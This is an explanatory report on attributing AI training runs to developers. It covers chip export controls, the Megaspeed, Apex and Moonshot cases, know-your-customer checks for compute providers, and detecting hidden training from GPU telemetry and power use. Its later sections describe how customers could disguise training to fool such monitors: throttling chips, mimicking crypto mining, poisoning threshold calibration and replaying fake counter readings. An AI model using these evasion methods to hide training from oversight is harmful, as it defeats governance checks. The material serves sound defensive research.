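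The Financial Times reported that Nvidia has told its cloud partners that at least 51 per cent of their services must go to non-Chinese firms. One Singapore-based group replied that it was hard to find enough such clients outside the United States. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Nvidia gave the instruction orally and has neither confirmed nor denied it. To comply, a provider would need to know which of its customers are Chinese, which can be hard to tell when a customer is a subsidiary registered elsewhere.

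Smuggling is a separate channel. Epoch AI has estimated how many restricted chips smugglers have moved into China, excluding chips that Chinese customers use over a network. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, has used Chinese government records, trade data and company data to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes. This kind of evidence can show that a chip is in China, but it doesn't cover the far larger number of chips that stay in Malaysia and serve Chinese customers from there.

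ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says its estimate required far too much guesswork because both channels were uncertain. It calls for the United States government to be able to examine the operations of cloud companies of every size, even if it does not interfere with them. Journalists and officials have examined one such company in some detail.

### Who owns Megaspeed?

Megaspeed International is a neocloud in Singapore that serves Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. It has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. American authorities suspect that it let some of them go on to China, which would have been illegal. The company denies this. Renting computing power to Chinese customers was generally lawful at the time.

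Megaspeed International began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its current name in March 2023, according to business filings that Reuters examined for an article in The Standard (2026). It is wholly owned by another Singapore company, Swiftdata, which was formed in October 2023. The same director and company secretary are the only officers listed in either company's filings. The director joined Swiftdata's board on 31 October 2023 and Megaspeed's less than two weeks later.

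Reports differ even on the spelling of the director's name. Reuters gives it as Tan Yong Peng, while The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) gives it as Tan Yong Pong. A compliance officer who searched a database under the wrong spelling might miss his other companies.

On 11 November 2026 a reporter from The Straits Times went to Swiftdata's registered address. An interior design firm seemed to be occupying it, and the firm's co-founder denied knowing Swiftdata, Megaspeed or anyone connected with them. Megaspeed's office, in a tower in the business district, had shown no sign of activity when the newspaper visited in October 2025, and a tenant said it had always been empty. These findings look suspicious but prove little, because many lawful holding companies have no staff and a neocloud's equipment and engineers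 can be in another country. The visits do show that the registered addresses would not help anyone find the people in charge.

Reuters and The Straits Times name Swiftdata's officers but not its owners. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* describes Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, as the controlling shareholder, but the filings name only Swiftdata. Both could be true if she controls Swiftdata, but proving that would take a shareholder register or a private agreement. Her role in management is also unclear. She left Megaspeed's board in 2023, on the day Tan joined it, but the company says she officially left in August 2025.

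Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. That revenue was too small to pay for the new assets, so the money must have come from elsewhere. The company's cash flow statement for 2024 recorded only $844,555 spent on investing activities. The mismatch between that figure and the growth in assets does not prove anything improper, because accountants can enter equipment purchases under other headings and a parent's accounts may treat its subsidiaries' spending differently.

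The corporate structure below Megaspeed is easier to follow. Its financial statements for 2024 list seven subsidiaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Australia and the United States. Records collected by Sayari, a trade and ownership data company, show that most of Megaspeed's shipments went to two of them, Speedmatrix in Malaysia and PT Megaspeed International Indonesia. The latest recorded shipment, a circuit board for Nvidia processors, reached Speedmatrix on 18 November 2025. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list five months earlier, but the board may have come from existing stock or from another seller. These records support the claim that hardware went to Malaysia and Indonesia, but they cannot show whether it stayed there.

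### Alibaba's money

Megaspeed's clearest link to a Chinese developer is through its financing. On 18 June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged specified computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to a Singapore company called Apex Enterprise Solutions. Such a pledge secures a debt or a promise. Speedmatrix could keep using the equipment, but Apex would have a claim on it if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The agreement, which The Straits Times found in corporate records, was still active in November 2026.

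Apex's ownership is much better documented than Megaspeed's. Its immediate parent is Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding, and its ultimate parent is Alibaba Group Holding. One of Apex's directors has also been a director of Alibaba Cloud's Singapore company since 2016, and Apex's registered address is in a building that Alibaba leases with its shopping subsidiary Lazada. Apex describes its business as procurement. Although Apex's name doesn't reveal the link to Alibaba, an investigator who found it on a contract could trace the company to Alibaba with an ordinary search of company records.

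Culper Research, an American short-seller, suggested in May 2026 that Alibaba had sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, so its claim needed independent support. Some came in November, when a person familiar with the matter, unnamed in CNA's report, said that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance rent for computing capacity in South-East Asia and had received pledges of assets in return. The source added that such prepayments are common in the industry. Tencent's reported deal with Oracle also included a large upfront payment.

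That version does not refute Culper's, because a customer who pays years of rent in advance is lending the provider money to buy chips, whatever the contract calls it. But the legal consequences may differ, because a customer who prepays has only rented the chips, while a financier who controls the buyer might count as their real owner.

In December 2026 Reuters examined internal Megaspeed records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. According to Mint, they covered $13.3 billion of contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to US restrictions on exports to China. Apex appears in some of the largest entries, including a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's. Both amended an existing agreement for computing services, which fits the account of a customer renting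 capacity.

The order and the deposit each work out at about $3.45 million per system, which suggests that Apex was financing the hardware by advancing roughly its full cost. A tenant's deposit of a few months' rent would be far smaller than the price of the machine. However, the entries record approvals, and an approved contract may later change or fall through. The $13.3 billion is therefore not directly comparable with the $7.5 billion of chips that Megaspeed has reportedly bought.

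The records do not show who used the computing power, whether anyone in China logged in, or whether any hardware reached China. Alibaba also sells computing power to others, so even if it paid for everything in Apex's name, one of its customers might have developed a given model. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba was one of Megaspeed's major customers, and Alibaba is known to have trained its own models in the region. It is reasonable to suspect that it trained some of them on Megaspeed's chips, but confirming this would take usage logs or testimony from engineers, and contract approvals contain neither.

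### Suspicion, blacklisting and denial

American officials have investigated for longer than journalists and have powers that journalists lack. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Commerce agents and Singapore police later inspected sites and interviewed Alice Huang, before the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Singapore and Malaysia have also been investigating whether servers that passed through Malaysia went on to destinations that exporters had not declared.

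An on-site check is a good way to investigate suspected diversion. An inspector can compare a list of serial numbers with the machines in the racks. A complete match would be strong evidence against diversion up to that day, unless someone had brought the machines back for the inspection. Any missing machines would at least need to be explained. The inspector would learn little about customers who use the machines remotely. Megaspeed has announced its own check and has hired an American law firm to lead a census of its processors. A full census could establish where the chips are, but not who has used them.

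On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put seven companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. American firms need a licence to supply a listed company, and the government will probably refuse one. The seven were Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata, three Malaysian subsidiaries including Speedmatrix, the Thai subsidiary, and Apex, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. The Indonesian subsidiary was not listed, although Sayari's data show it as one of the two main recipients of Megaspeed's shipments.

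Listing a company is an administrative decision, and no court had convicted Megaspeed of anything. The department's wording on Apex was especially cautious, citing a "significant risk" that Apex was involved in chip smuggling or could become involved. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* reports that Bloomberg's reporters could not tell which findings had led to the decision. The government may hold unpublished evidence. The information it has made public establishes that Apex and Megaspeed had a commercial relationship and that officials were suspicious about where the chips went.

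Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted chips subject to American restrictions. That denial does not rule out that Apex prepaid billions of dollars for chips in Malaysia or that Alibaba trained models on them, because Washington allowed such arrangements for years. Megaspeed has denied all wrongdoing and says that it complies with American export controls. On the public evidence, both companies could be telling the truth about diversion even if Chinese developers used most of Megaspeed's capacity.

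### Moonshot in Thailand and in a Beijing filing

In the Megaspeed case, investigators looked for the users of a large stock of chips they already knew about. For Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, they started with a known developer and a finished model and looked for the chips used to train it. Moonshot released the model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The company says Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, is the world's largest model whose parameters anyone can download.

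On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot in a post on X of secretly distilling Fable, a model made by the American developer Anthropic. Distillation means training one model on another's output, in this case to copy Fable's abilities. According to *白宮指控「月之暗面」Kimi K3 違規使用Nvidia晶片*, a report in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, Kratsios also wrote that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and was using them in Thailand, probably to train its models. The United States does not allow sales of these chips to China.

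In his claim about the hardware, Kratsios stated as fact that Moonshot had the servers and used them in Thailand, but he called training only the probable purpose. According to press reports, his post named a type of chip and a country, but no data centre, operator, owner or dates. He said that the United States had information about the distillation, but the government has not released it, so outsiders cannot check it. A White House official has access to far better sources than a newspaper does, and he would be embarrassed if the claim proved false. He also had a political reason to make it just after a Chinese model had come close to the best American ones. His statement is a serious allegation, but not a published finding.

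It is also unclear what the alleged offence was, because a company that has "obtained" servers may have rented or bought them. If Moonshot rented them from a Thai or other foreign provider, American regulators had little authority over the arrangement in July, before the November 2026 rule. If Moonshot bought them, directly or through a front company, the export itself could have broken the rules.

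Moonshot did not comment at the time, according to Infobae's summary of reporting by the American broadcaster CNBC. The company has since disputed that K3 owes its performance to distillation, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*, but distillation is a separate accusation.

Four unnamed sources later told CNBC that Moonshot had tried during 2026 to rent Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, in Europe. One described clusters of 8,000 or more chips, and one said the talks had continued after Kratsios's post. None reported a completed deal. Two said Moonshot mainly wanted the chips for inference, although a third knew of interest in training as well. The talks make the claim that Moonshot rented such chips in Thailand more plausible, but they also suggest that it might have used them to serve customers.

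In November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published an analysis concluding that Moonshot and three other Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips for their latest models. If he is right, this supports the part of the allegation about the type of chip. The analysis cannot confirm which country the chips were in, because a Blackwell chip does the same arithmetic in Thailand as in Shenzhen.

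In a separate case, Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that a filing with regulators in Beijing named Moonshot as the lessee of 32 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, under contracts from August. The filing valued the servers at 432 million yuan ($64.8 million) and gave their location as China, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's China Spy Fallout Deepens*. Having the servers in China would be far more serious than renting them abroad, because the chips cannot legally enter China without an American licence, and it was unclear whether anyone had obtained one. Moonshot disputed the accuracy of the documents, and its name disappeared from them after Bloomberg asked it for comment.

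The price offers a partial check on the servers' location. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* reports that each server was worth 13.5 million yuan (about $2 million), about 350 per cent more than the going rate in the United States. Tom's Hardware reported that a B300 system sold for about $600,000 internationally but had recently fetched $2.8 million in China. The valuation is easier to explain if the servers were in China, where buyers paid a premium for scarce hardware, but it does not help show that Moonshot was the lessee.

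The company may have changed the filing to correct a clerical error or to hide a lease, since in either case it would have removed the name once a journalist pointed it out. Earlier drafts, bank transfers or delivery papers could show which it was. An investigator should at least save a dated copy of any public record before asking the company about it, because the original entry may be gone the next day.

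Even if every detail in the original filing was correct, it would not explain how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which came out in July, a month before the contracts. The quantity is also far too small. Servers of this type normally hold eight chips, so 32 servers would hold 256. If each chip did five times as much useful work as the H100s in the earlier example, all 256 would still need about six years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The filing, if accurate, is evidence that restricted chips reached a Chinese company inside China, but it neither supports nor weakens the claim about Thailand.

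The table gives, for each case, the link that the public evidence supports and the link that is still missing.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Link established | Link missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and ByteDance in South-East Asia, 2025 | Two unnamed people with direct knowledge | Developers to a region, if the sources are right | Provider, site and date of any particular run |
| Tencent and Oracle, 2026 | Unnamed sources; the reported price; a later report that Oracle cancelled | Customer to provider, if the reports are right | Type of chip, sites, any run |
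| DayOne and ByteDance | The operator's description of its largest customer | Operator to a probable customer | Which buildings the customer uses, and for what |
| Megaspeed's ownership | Company filings; visits to addresses | Megaspeed to Swiftdata | The people who own Swiftdata |
| Apex and Megaspeed | The pledge of June 2024; internal contract approvals; an unnamed source on prepayments | Alibaba to Apex, and Apex to Megaspeed and Speedmatrix | End users; any model trained on the chips |
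| Suspected diversion by Megaspeed | Criminal investigation; Entity List decision | None in public; both companies deny diversion | Particular chips in China, and who received them |
| Moonshot in Thailand | White House statement without published proof | None independently; officials allege that Moonshot used GB300 servers there | Owner, operator and site; proof of training |
| Moonshot's servers in China | A regulatory filing that later changed; the valuation | Moonshot to 32 servers in the original filing, which it disputes | Independent proof of the lease and the location |

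## What can a compute provider find out about its customers and their workloads?

The journalists who investigated Megaspeed found contracts and a pledge of equipment, but no usage logs. A compute provider has such logs or can collect them, and it has the customer's contract, payment records and login addresses. Whether it can attribute a training run depends on how well it checks its customers and how much it can infer from the way they use its chips.

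### Know-your-customer checks

In 2023 American law did not require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed requiring this for customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The customer would provide proof of incorporation, its registered address, a tax number and a list of its directors and senior managers. It would also name its beneficial owners and give their nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. The provider would check these details against company registers at home and abroad. It would also ask what the computing power was for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer was renting it to.

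The proposal uses the United States Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner: a person who exercises substantial control over a company, or who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it. That definition is suited to finding the criminal behind a shell company, but it works less well for the invented chain, where the customer of record belongs to a large technology group. If the group's shares trade on a stock exchange, perhaps nobody owns a quarter of it, and the provider would learn only the names of a few executives, when it needs the name of the group to attribute the run. A check designed for computing power should therefore cover the ultimate parent company as well as individuals.

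These checks would be excessive for a student who rents one chip for an afternoon, so Egan and Heim would apply them only above a threshold. They suggested setting it initially at the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. If a customer's needs were unclear at first, the provider would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and would cut off the customer if they reached the threshold without completing the checks. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the 32,000 chips in the invented chain would trigger these warnings on days 45 and 72. The provider would probably learn the scale of the customer's needs much sooner, because a customer who wants thousands of scarce chips normally has to negotiate with the sales team.

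The provider would keep a record of each large request it granted or refused. It would also report customers who matched a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. Warning signs might include a name on the Entity List, directors with ties to a country of concern, large data flows to or from such a country, and money of unclear origin. The provider would refuse service to customers the rules excluded, and a regulator could order it to suspend a customer already using the chips.

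Some of the companies in the Megaspeed case would have been easy to check in this way. Company records list Alibaba as Apex's ultimate parent, so a provider renting to Apex could have found the connection in a day. Swiftdata would have been harder, since the press has not identified its owners. But a provider, unlike a reporter, can withhold the chips until the customer says who owns it.

### What banks do, and what they pass on

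American banks already take the same steps to prevent money laundering. They verify the identities of a new customer and its beneficial owners, assess the risk, and look more closely at customers who seem risky. They then monitor the account and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network.

Banks' experience with reporting rules suggests that a legal duty achieves little without enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split their money into smaller sums, a practice known as structuring. A developer could likewise try to split a training run into smaller jobs to stay below a reporting threshold.

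Shell companies remain a problem for banks. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal rule requiring companies to report their owners, due to begin in January 2024, would help compute providers as well. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider that wants to know who owns an American customer still has to ask the customer.

A bank also checks only its own customers. When a payment crosses several banks, those in the middle have never dealt with the sender. American regulators address this with the "travel rule", which requires the sender's bank to include the sender's name, address and account number with the payment order for any transfer of $3,000 or more. Each bank along the way must forward what it receives. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, recommends similar rules to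 other countries. An investigator who examines a bank in the middle can therefore learn who sent the money without first obtaining the records of every bank before it.

Egan and Heim's proposal has no such rule for computing power. Its closest equivalent is the inquiry into anyone who rents from the customer. Under a travel rule for compute, each reseller would identify its customer and that customer's ultimate parent to its supplier, and report how many chips the customer would use and for what. In the invented chain, the neocloud could then connect the names of the subsidiary and the technology group to its own record of 69 million chip-hours, information that resale otherwise separates.

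Such a rule would be harder to run than the one for banks. A payment happens once, while a reseller can move chips between customers every hour and would have to update the record each time. The supplier would also have to refuse capacity to resellers who sent no record, including those in countries that did not require one. Resellers would object to giving their customer list to a company that could poach those customers. They could encrypt the names so that only a regulator could read them, but then the supplier could not check them. The rule also would not expose a false name given at the start, since every firm in the chain would pass it on.

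### Estimating the size of a run

A provider can estimate how much computing a customer uses without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues describe two approaches. The first applies the formula for training compute to billing records and assumes that the chips ran at a certain share of their peak performance. The second replaces that assumption with measurements, such as how busy each chip's processing cores were or how much data passed through its memory.

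This assumption can determine whether a run counts as large. Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The invented chain needs only 32,000 because each of its chips does nearly twice as much useful work. A provider that assumed the slower speed would estimate the run at about 5.3 × 10²⁵ operations, just over half the 10²⁶ threshold that the run had actually reached. Measurements from the chips would correct the mistake.

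Network traffic can also show that the reseller has divided its 48,000 chips among three customers, which invoices cannot. Only chips working on the same model have a reason to exchange data constantly, so if the neocloud recorded which machines communicated with each other, it would see three separate groups. It could then correctly report three smaller runs, though it would still know only the reseller's name.

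### Telling training from inference

The simplest clue is what the customer ordered. Tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network suggest large-scale training, especially if the customer keeps them for weeks. Once a training job is running, Heim and colleagues expect the chips to stay about equally busy throughout and to exchange data in regular patterns. They also expect little traffic between the cluster and the internet, whereas a cluster that serves users has to receive their requests and send back answers.

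Training and inference also differ in their power use. In each step of training, the chips calculate how the model's parameters should change and then exchange their results. They draw more power while calculating, so the power use of a large run rises and falls about once a second. Inference usually has no such steady rhythm, because requests of different lengths keep arriving and finishing.

The six commercial providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed said they often collected this kind of information already, to improve their services. To use it for oversight, a provider would collect it from known examples of training and inference on each type of large cluster it offers, and develop a test to tell them apart. It would ask each large customer to declare what it was doing, compare the declaration with the test result, and investigate further if the two did not match.

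Training is not always easy to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then learns from them, so a training run can spend much of its time on what looks like inference even if nobody is trying to hide the training.

### How accurate are the tests?

As of 2024, the best evidence came from researchers who had classified AI jobs on a university computing system with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues (2024) doubted that the result would carry over to commercial clusters, which are more varied. They also thought a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake could lead a provider to report an innocent customer to a regulator.

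Researchers have since tested larger collections of jobs and tried to fool their own tests. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Once a second they read nine counters built into the chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work as training.

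Even a small rate of false alarms matters if training is rare. If a provider tested 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were training, and got the same error rates, it would catch about 99 of the 100 but also flag about 300 other jobs, so three out of four alarms would be false. A provider can avoid most of these false alarms by testing only customers with thousands of chips, since large-scale training is much more common among them.

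Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training using 20 families of techniques, such as slowing the chips down, mimicking cryptocurrency mining or mixing training with inference. A classifier trained only on undisguised jobs missed many of the disguised ones. After training on the other disguises, it classified an unfamiliar one correctly 92.2 per cent of the time on average. Detection was lowest, at between 43 and 87 per cent, when the evader had studied the inner workings of an earlier version. The classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguises spread over several chips. This is encouraging because large runs always use many chips, but the biggest machines in the experiment had eight GPUs, and a large run uses thousands of such machines.

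Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured electricity use directly by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

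Their most successful disguise changed only a small set of added parameters and hid these updates among long stretches of inference. Without having seen this disguise before, the classifier caught it between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the language model. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised detection to at least 98 per cent. The disguise limits what the developer can change in the model, so it is poorly suited to building a large new one. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent, which would add considerably to the bill of a customer paying by the hour.

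A provider could also test whether customers are doing what they declared, without needing examples of every possible disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test that flags any current unlike that recorded from a single H200 while it was idle or doing inference. The test flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training. It wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of the periods when the chip was generating text and 0.1 per cent of those when it was idle. When Kimpson hid short bursts of training among inference, the test caught all 188, typically within three seconds.

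A dishonest customer could sabotage this test while the provider is setting it up. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold. The test then completely failed to detect one kind of training that shared the chip with inference. This sabotage would be hard to notice, because the test raised no extra false alarms and still recognised undisguised training. A provider should therefore record its own jobs for this step, before the customer has access to the machines.

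Monitoring a whole building would be cheaper than putting a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting the rhythm of training in the readings of a single power meter. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each step enormously, hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, this disguise increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by between 93 and 267 per cent.

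These results are less certain than they look because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre with many GPUs. They also assumed that one job accounted for 90 per cent of the computing load behind the meter. A run on 32,000 H100s at Abilene would account for only a few per cent of the load there, so its cycle would be much harder to detect. A provider could place meters closer to the machines, but other equipment with a similar cycle could still cause a false alarm.

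### What a bare-metal tenant can hide

Cloud customers have different amounts of control over the machines they rent. In a managed service, the provider runs the underlying software and the customer submits jobs to it. A bare-metal tenant rents entire machines and installs its own operating system, so it controls the software that reads the chips' counters.

Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the counter readings are genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that whoever controls the machine could invent the readings, or record them during a permitted job and replay them during a forbidden one. Saleh K. (2026) likewise notes in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs provide little usage data that an outsider can trust. A provider that relied on counters alone would therefore learn least about the tenants best able to falsify the readings.

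The provider would still have evidence that the tenant cannot rewrite. It usually runs the network switches and can meter the power supply, and both kinds of data help to identify training. It could also fit probes to a sample of its machines. Gargiulo and Kulp regard the need for physical access as a drawback of their method, because a government inspector would have to enter the building and perhaps stay there, but a provider already has staff on site.

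### When the record names the wrong party

Even with a perfect test for training workloads, a provider would learn only that someone had trained a model on certain machines. To identify who, it has to rely on its customer records, which may point to the wrong party even if it did every check properly. Lawful resale is likely the most common reason, since a neocloud can have a complete file on a reseller that has never trained a model.

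If someone rents chips through a stolen account, the provider's records point to the account's owner, much as the attack in Lin's example pointed to Karen's computer. Theft is unlikely to work for long in a large run, because the account holder would complain about the bill. At $2.80 per chip-hour, roughly the recent market rate for an H100, the run in the invented chain would cost more than $190 million.

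A nominee who lends a name to the real customer is hard to detect, because the nominee will not complain, the company exists, its papers are genuine and its director answers the telephone. Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers adopt the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company and its owners. The most promising question is where the money comes from, because a small company with no products would struggle to explain how it can spend $190 million on computing. Documents are becoming less reliable as evidence. Heim and colleagues point to websites that claim to use AI to produce convincing images of fake identity documents, and they expect that forgers could make business documents in the same way.

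The provider may also have reasons not to investigate too closely. Refusing a customer this large means losing a lot of revenue, and some providers own a stake in the developers they serve. Heim and colleagues think such ties give both sides an unusually strong incentive to collude in false reporting. They recommend outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection in these cases.

### Objections to the checks

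Customers expect a cloud company not to look at their work, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from reading a customer's data. Advocates of the checks reply that providers need only billing records and physical measurements, most of which they already collect. This is a good answer for code and personal data, but a weaker one for identity checks, which would require people's home addresses and identity numbers, sometimes across borders. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that European privacy law could conflict with an American duty to report European customers.

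Trade secrets are harder to protect than personal data, because a competitor can infer when to expect a new model from just the size and date of a run, and several of the largest providers develop models of their own. Physical measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used them to recover a model's structure and parameters. Providers can reduce the risk by measuring less. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well after they cut the number of measurements per second by a factor of 256, and Rahman and Tajdari needed only one reading a second. Heim and colleagues also propose letting providers report only suspected violations to the government, instead of sending it data on every customer. In future, a chip might certify a fact about a job without revealing anything else, but nobody had fully tested this in commercial use when Heim and colleagues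 wrote.

The cost of the checks worries smaller providers. Financial firms in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with rules against financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim argued that a high threshold would limit the checks to a handful of customers and a few large providers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which could easily afford them. The checks would now reach smaller providers too, because neoclouds much smaller than these companies sign contracts worth billions of dollars, and the Megaspeed case shows that some of the hardest questions about ownership arise there. But providers with contracts that large can afford the checks, since a thorough investigation of one customer would cost very little compared with the $1.2 billion that Tencent reportedly agreed to pay Datasection. The burden would become serious if a government left the threshold unchanged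 while ordinary training runs grew past it, so Egan and Heim want regular reviews.

Providers also fear that customers will move to countries that require fewer checks on them. Foreign customers may have another reason to leave if they think an American provider will pass their information to its government. Egan and Heim concede that a country acting alone could lose business this way, and they propose common international standards modelled on those for banks. Heim and colleagues go further and suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt the checks. This would give other governments a strong reason to join, but only while those chips remain clearly better than the alternatives. Heim and colleagues admit that it could also harm American chip makers. They call for research on how many customers would leave, which is still unknown.

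## Can a run divided among several providers be traced to one developer?

Even a provider that checks its customers and measures their jobs can observe only its own machines. If a developer splits one run among several providers, each provider measures only part of it.

Suppose the developer in the invented chain rents 8,000 H100s from each of four providers instead of 32,000 from a single neocloud. Over the same 90 days, each provider would record about 17 million chip-hours and estimate the run at:

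10²⁶ ÷ 4 = 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the law required providers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, none of the four providers would have anything to report. Each provider's customer would also stay below 50 per cent of the threshold, where Egan and Heim proposed the first warning. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would produce four reports, but they might name four different companies, and the regulator could not tell from the reports that they described one run.

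Dividing a run does not change the developer's duties. The European Union's thresholds apply to all the compute used to train a model, so a developer that used four providers would still have to notify the Commission. But a regulator would need the records of all four to check on a developer that did not report.

Researchers call it "compute structuring" when a developer divides or disguises its jobs to avoid regulation, by analogy with the structuring of cash payments. Developers also have ordinary reasons to divide a run. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in several data centres, and they expect the practice to spread because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. When one company operates all the sites, its records cover the whole run, so tracing the run to its developer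 becomes a problem only when the sites belong to different providers.

### How training works over distant sites

In the simplest method, each site trains a complete copy of the model on a different part of the data. The sites then combine what their copies have learned and continue from the same parameters. Inside a normal cluster, this happens after every step, over very fast links. An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V3. Training it would take about 235,000 exchanges. At 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take eight days, and the run about 5,000 years.

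DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2023, lets each site train alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its accumulated changes. Later methods also compress what the sites send. Some developers instead split the model into consecutive pieces, so no site has to hold all of it. The table shows what these methods have achieved over the internet. The compute figures for Consilience and Orion-100B come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

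| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 38 minutes of computing, then 7 of exchange |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Not given |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 94.5 per cent of the time spent computing |
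| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos, 2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | About 65 per cent of data-centre speed, for 82 per cent of the time |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) claims the largest run of this kind by compute. The Orion-100B model has more parameters, but *Orion-100B* (Cruz) reports that the team stopped training after about two days to save money, so the run used only about a seven-hundredth as much compute. The company 0G advertises a 2025 test with 107 billion parameters, but describes it as a demonstration of a training framework, not a finished model.

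Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B on a broad test of knowledge, although Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower on five of the other six tests. The comparison shows that the method works, but not how much it reduces performance, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and learned from different data.

Epoch AI gives a better estimate of how much extra compute a divided run needs. Copies of a model diverge when they train separately, and in published experiments, going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. On that trend, a run divided among four sites would need about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at one site. The experiments used much smaller models, and the efficiency loss seems to shrink as models grow, so the true figure may be lower. Either way, a developer with a strong reason to divide its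 run could afford the extra compute.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still take about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI found that training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for the largest conventional runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will do so this decade, because small companies and volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. A company that can pay four cloud providers does not face that limit. Research at large companies is also moving quickly. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in April that a newer version of DiLoCo had reached a training result over internet-scale connections more than 20 times faster than conventional methods.

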